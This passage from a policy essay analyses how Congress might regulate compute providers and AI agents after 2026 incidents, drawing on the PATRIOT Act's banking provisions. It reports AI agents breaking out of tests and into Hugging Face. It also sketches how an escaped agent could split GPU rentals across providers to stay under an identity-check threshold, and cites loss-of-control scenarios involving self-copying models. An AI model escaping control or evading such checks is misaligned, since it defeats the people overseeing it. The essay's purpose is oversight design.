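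The bill's sponsors had introduced it only in September. Opponents complained that the Senate skipped the usual committee hearings and written report, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). This Congress could therefore pass a bill quickly when the president wanted it and enough Democrats agreed.

Rules on computing power also advanced, because of China. At the end of October, the chipmaker Nvidia was caught up in a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage and chip smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of both parties then pushed to add chip export bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, 35 days after the story broke, three of the bills got the last approval they needed from a committee chairman.

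One of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The remote access ban would require customer checks, as the Commerce Department's November rule already does in some cases. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

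The episode resembles October 2001 more closely than anything Congress did about agents does. Members had worked on the three bills for months before the scandal, and the bills could pass as part of the defence bill, as Title III had passed as part of the anti-terrorism bill. Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the previous year's defence bill. But by December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive was answering hostile questions on national television, and the company was in a poor position to object.

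### Why the response to the agents was slower

Nobody had died, and most voters probably had no personal reason to fear what happened to Hugging Face. That must have mattered, but the chip bills show that a measure with enough other help can advance without deaths.

In 2001 supporters of the banking rules could attach them to a bill the president wanted. Trump, by contrast, has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, saying it could hold back American technology, MeriTalk reports. In early September his officials urged the G20, the group of large economies, to take a hands-off approach too. Most Republicans at Hawley's hearing stayed close to the president's position and stressed competition with China, a concern that also helped the chip bills.

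Banks had fought the rules of 1998 and 2000, whereas several AI executives called for regulation. Their support may not make a law easier to pass, because much of the industry wants a national law that replaces state laws. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for "a harmonized national approach", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Many legislators won't accept such a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

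The FRONTIER Act became part of this dispute. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

Hawley also distrusted the companies' requests because he objected to proposals that would exempt AI firms from antitrust law so they could cooperate, or let them help write the rules.

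Congress also had far more proposals to choose from than in 2001. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. They ranged from tax credits for training workers to a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. In October 2001 staff had only two similar money-laundering bills to merge. Shutdown orders for models, audits and lawsuits are harder to combine, and different agencies would handle them.

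These explanations overlap, and one episode can't show how much each contributed. The president's position probably mattered most before the elections, because a bill he opposed would have needed two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and his party controlled both.

### Is the window still open?

On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had "essentially shut". What happened next gives some support to the view that the incidents changed little in Washington. The White House responded to demands for action with a voluntary accord, and by November Congress was focused largely on Nvidia and data centres' electricity. Repeated disclosures, including some about government websites, had not forced a vote. If people come to expect such incidents, the next one may need to be much worse to have the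 same effect.

Polls are weak evidence that the bills will pass. Lieu's office cites one in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but it comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Popular measures can also fail, as gun background checks did in 2013 with about the same level of support.

The elections are the main reason to think the window for legislation is still open. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). House members have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and advise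 Congress on how to respond.

Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, says Congress could pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Republicans hope to meet the same deadline with the AI bill that Obernolte co-wrote in the summer, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

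Forty-five days is also an unusually short time for a law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act came almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

For now the absorbed view fits the record better, at least for rules on agents. The change of majority in January may help these bills by giving their supporters the chairmanships, as the change of Senate control in June 2001 helped Levin's. But these supporters, unlike Levin's, face a president opposed to the whole idea. To override a veto, the new Democratic majorities would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

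## What would proposals on compute and agents need to pass after an incident?

Customer checks for compute providers could plausibly pass after another incident, at least for foreign customers. They have a draft text and supporters in both parties, and Congress could add them to the annual defence bill. Identification for AI agents has much less preparation and political support. The history of Title III suggests seven conditions that help a bill of this kind pass, but one successful law isn't enough evidence that all seven are necessary. The aviation security act passed in 2001 without one of them, a ready text.

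### A text and the evidence behind it

Title III mostly amended an existing law. Section 312, for instance, went into the part of the US Code that covered suspicious activity reports, so its drafters could rely on definitions, penalties and a Treasury bureau that were already in place.

Compute proposals have a partial equivalent in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Remote Access Security Act would amend. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access shows the risk of acting without that amendment. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The bureau then issued the rule without the bill. It also maintains that supplying Chinese companies with this kind of remote access has been illegal since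 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Any company that sues will cite the bureau's earlier support for the bill. Courts have been readier to uphold what Congress enacted on money laundering than what FinCEN added, and they may treat remote access rules the same way.

Export law also barely covers an American customer using an American data centre. For agents, there is no existing statute that new rules could build on. The closest is the federal law against hacking, which punishes damage but doesn't require identification.

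Levin also had evidence, often for particular clauses. He explained in the Congressional Record that his investigators had found prosecutors often lacked the time to chase laundered money across borders, so section 317 lets a court appoint a receiver to do it. There is good published evidence on how AI agents broke out of a test in July, but little on who rents computing power under a false name, how often, and what for.

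Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said after the agent incidents that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient", and called for mandatory ones. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would let a government agency demand the information it needs to investigate an incident. Congress could start investigating without either. Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, and from January their chairmen can issue subpoenas. Levin's staff started from criminal cases and followed the accounts. A committee could similarly start from ten break-ins that ran on rented servers and ask each provider what it had known about the customer. The answers would be useful even if they showed that customer checks were pointless.

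### Sponsors and an agency

Sarbanes co-sponsored Levin's bill and chaired the committee that handled it. AI bills have many sponsors from both parties, and those sponsors can work quickly. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks.

But several committees share responsibility for the subject. The AI Kill Switch Act is before the House Homeland Security Committee and the Remote Access Security Act is before Senate Banking, while changes to the hacking law would normally go to Judiciary. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. A single title on compute and agents might need the consent of several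 chairmen, any of whom could refuse, as Gramm did in 2000.

The agency matters because most of the detail comes after the vote. Levin told the Senate that the Treasury had 180 days to write rules for section 312, and that banks would have to comply after 270 days even if the rules weren't ready. Banks therefore had until 23 July 2002. The deadline was a sensible way to stop officials from stalling, but it depended on banks already having some idea of what a careful check involved.

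The Commerce Department can act quickly when the White House wants it to. It released the November rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday, with comments open until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In its announcement, the bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

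A rule made this way can disappear just as fast. On 29 September 2025 the bureau extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, with immediate effect. To comply, exporters had to learn who ultimately owned their foreign customers (Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025)). Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, the bureau suspended the rule for a year (Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025)). A president can't so easily bargain away a duty that Congress has written into a statute with a fixed starting date, as it did with the shell bank ban.

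Choosing a regulator for AI agents is harder. NIST, the standards agency, has no examiners. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is a possible choice, but the administration proposed cutting its funding for 2027 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before they decide what to regulate, because hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years.

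### The industry and a larger bill

In October 2001 Citigroup asked for an exception instead of fighting the shell bank ban. AI developers reacted similarly when the Biden administration proposed that they report safety tests on their most advanced models. According to Winter and Bullock, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the idea and asked for changes to what they would report and how often. Two days after the midterm elections, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported a similar request from the coalition Chamber of Progress.

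Compute providers, by contrast, would pay for customer checks and gain little from them. Congress could protect them from lawsuits, as it protects banks that file suspicious activity reports. The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, and one sponsor said it would give them "legal clarity" (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

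The banking rules passed as part of a bill that the president wanted. Customer checks for compute could be added to the defence bill, since the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to it. A section on verification would fit beside a ban on remote access by Chinese companies. Agent identification has no equally obvious bill to join, and the best candidate may be a national AI law that replaces state laws. Much of the industry wants that law badly enough to accept something in return, but everyone who opposes overriding the states would then oppose the combined bill.

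### An incident that fits the remedy

The link between the attacks and the foreign-bank rules only had to be plausible. The hijackers had needed money, and few members of Congress asked whether any of it had passed through a shell bank.

By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face was a poor occasion for customer checks. The agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, so a compute provider that ran a check could at most have learned that its customer was OpenAI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical incident that fits better in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers that agency would need. After an event like that, people would immediately ask who had rented the computers. For agent identifiers,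 a fitting incident might be a wave of fraudulent purchases by agents whose operators nobody can find.

### A model title

Four sections of Title III translate into a short title on compute and agents. The wording and the numbers here are invented.

1. Customers (from section 326). A provider must verify the identity of any customer, American or foreign, before it supplies more than 1,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If an AI agent manages the account, the provider must also record who is responsible for the agent.
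2. Resellers (from section 313). A provider may not supply a reseller that fails to verify its own customers or refuses to show how it does so.
3. Queries (from section 314). Investigators may send a name, a payment card, an internet address or an agent identifier to all providers through the Commerce Department. Providers must search their records and report any match within two days.
4. Foreign providers (from section 311). If the commerce secretary has reasonable grounds to find that a foreign provider shelters customers who attack computer systems, he may restrict its supply of American chips and software. He must act by regulation, and the provider may challenge the finding in court.

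The escaped agent that pays $2,688 to rent eight H100 chips for a week uses 1,344 chip-hours, so it reaches the limit of 1,000 after 125 hours, on the sixth day. If it splits the order evenly between two providers, each supplies 672 chip-hours and neither asks for identification. Congress could lower the limit to 500, but an agent using four providers would still avoid the check, and many more students would have to send in their passports.

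The comparison with section 326 fails when an agent uses its operator's identity documents, but the check is still worth having because it creates a record.

Bad resellers are hard to recognise. A bank with no office or staff is suspicious, but a reseller with neither may be ordinary, because it rents out other people's machines. The model title therefore focuses on what a reseller does about its customers. The November rule already takes a similar approach. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But banks need licences, so Harris could at least look up who supervised Standard Bank. Resellers don't need licences, and the Commerce Department's estimates of how many firms its 2024 draft would affect differ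 by a factor of more than seventy.

A query works best when investigators have something to search for, such as the two names the FBI had in August 2001. After an attack by agents, they are more likely to have internet addresses. OpenAI took a week to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents. A query might have shortened that time if the addresses led to a compute provider rather than to more hijacked machines. Two days may also be too slow, since software can copy itself to another provider in minutes.

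The analogy is weakest on power over foreign providers. A foreign bank needs its correspondent account whenever it pays in dollars, so the Treasury can hurt it at once. A data centre that already has its chips can run them for years without American help. The November rule has this limit too. Data centres that keep serving restricted customers without a licence face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threat will matter much less to a company that already has all the chips it wants than to one that plans to expand.

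### What banks had that compute providers lack

Banks had filed reports under the BSA for three decades when Title III passed. They had forms and compliance officers, examiners visited them, and FinCEN received their reports. When some banks complained that beneficial owners were hard to identify, Levin could answer that the Treasury could draw on plenty of expertise, from the Financial Action Task Force to its own tax officials. Even so, the identity rule for bank customers did not come out until 2003.

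Compute providers have no equivalent. If Congress ordered them to report suspicious customers next month, they would have no form to file and no agreed definition of suspicious activity, and the government would have few people able to read the reports. Even banks largely ignored the requirement to report cash transactions until the Bank of Boston case.

Mengesha and colleagues looked at the same gap from the government's side, rating whether a government could use particular powers, such as shutting down computing power, in time to deal with various AI emergencies. Officials seemed fairly able to improvise in cyberattacks and biological emergencies, which existing institutions already handle, but much less able to if an AI system escaped control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 powers rated, so a single missing one could defeat the response. The researchers assigned the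 ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 powers, and they describe the results as tentative. The general pattern is still believable because it matches what happened with banks.

Some of the missing practice could start now. Under the November rule, American companies that ship advanced chips to their operations in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries avoid the new licence but must report monthly. Voluntary reports under the Cloud Security Act would show the Commerce Department what providers notice and what they miss. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden-era reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. That burden is small, and worth accepting to find out whether anyone in the department can use the information.

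### Is it right to prepare for a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, makes the fullest published case for preparing AI measures in advance. It deals mainly with agreements between countries. Drawing on the 2008 financial crisis, a global ransomware attack in 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, it concludes that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. It recommends drafts with the main obligations settled beforehand, in separable parts, for existing bodies to enforce. One example is an American draft on phasing out certain refrigerant gases, which was complete years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

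Others have made similar proposals for national law. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) calls for "prepared legislation on the shelf" and for authority granted in advance to shut down a dangerous system. In *Helen Toner worries not super functional Congress will flub AI policy* (2024), Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked whether laws made "in a knee-jerk way" after a big crisis would be productive.

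The case for drafting proposals in advance is strongest if Congress will pass something within weeks of a disaster anyway. When a draft has been public for two years, its opponents have had time to find its faults. Critics of H.R. 3886, for example, already knew what they disliked and won several changes to section 311 of Title III. Nobody had comparable objections ready for section 326, which was new.

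Critics can answer that Congress and the public had already considered many of these measures and declined to adopt them, and that preparing proposals in advance amounts to waiting until nobody can oppose them. An attack is not evidence that banks will respect their customers' privacy or that one official can be trusted with broad powers, but it makes people who raise these doubts look indifferent to the victims. The attacks also helped to pass foreign-bank rules that would not have stopped the hijackers.

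Some advocates give the critics good grounds to object. The forum post *On using crises to shift political will for AI* advises readers to amplify the incidents that would justify their preferred policies. Anyone who follows that advice has chosen a policy before seeing the problem it is meant to solve. Chatham House, by contrast, explicitly says that it does not claim crises are desirable.

Another problem is who gets to see a proposal before a crisis. gabsherm's blog post *The Pre-Positioning Problem* describes how a three-page Treasury proposal, written months before the financial crisis, set the terms of the 2008 bank rescue. As with the PATRIOT Act and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, people in or close to government wrote the text. A draft that outsiders haven't seen can't benefit from their early criticism. If AI measures are prepared by similar insiders, the public will first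 read them when it is too late to object.

The critics are right about how people sell old proposals after a disaster. Their objection to drafting proposals in advance is less convincing, because the likely alternative is a worse draft. Much depends on whether the drafters publish the text and say beforehand which incidents it would not prevent. They should also expect to disagree among themselves. For example, *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* describes a law that sounds good but would be harmful, because it restricts the release of AI models but lets companies keep training them. A reader replied that such a law might help by discouraging investment.

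### Safeguards to write in beforehand

In the model title, the queries and the power over foreign providers should lapse unless Congress renews them, like the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers and unlike Title III. The House had wanted a two-year limit on the surveillance powers, and Senator Dianne Feinstein had suggested five, so that Congress could review how federal agents had used them. Automatic expiry can end a useful power by accident, as it did in 2020 when the two chambers failed to agree on section 215. That risk seems acceptable for untried powers. Customer checks should not expire automatically, because providers would hesitate to build systems for a duty that might end.

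Inflation has made the fixed threshold for cash reports cover more transactions over time, but a fixed threshold for AI models can cover less as the technology improves. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its best system. They would let an agency set and update such definitions, and they accept that this makes the rules less democratic. Congress could require a new figure every year for the model title's threshold of 1,000 chip-hours and cap the share of customers it may cover.

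Both providers and investigators need limits on secondary use. Providers should have to keep identity records separate from marketing, which section 314 never required of banks. Investigators should be able to use a query only for serious computer crime. Otherwise they will eventually use it in other kinds of cases, as they used the PATRIOT Act against a strip club owner. Even Levin thought the Act was too loose in this respect. He voted for a failed amendment by Feingold that would have kept existing limits on access to medical and financial records. Chatham House wants courts and strict transparency rules to limit any emergency powers over AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) pairs emergency plans with help for citizens who want to contest unlawful government uses of AI.

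Evaluation has to start before the duty to run checks does, because Title III left researchers without a comparison group. Congress could apply the duty to compute providers in three groups, chosen by lot and starting a year apart. Researchers could then compare abuse at providers with and without checks. Some criminals would move to providers not yet covered, which would also be useful to know. Each year the Commerce Department should publish how many queries it sent, how many found a match, and how many honest customers lost access.

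The last safeguard is to match the remedy to the failure. Before a vote, sponsors should have to state what each section would have changed in the incident that prompted it. In the break-in at Hugging Face, three of the four sections in the model title would have changed nothing, and the queries would have made a difference of perhaps a few days. If the title is in separable parts, as Chatham House recommends, Congress can pass the sections that address the incident and hold the rest. In July 2026 it could have passed the queries together with mandatory incident reports from AI developers, and left the customer checks until an incident involved a customer.
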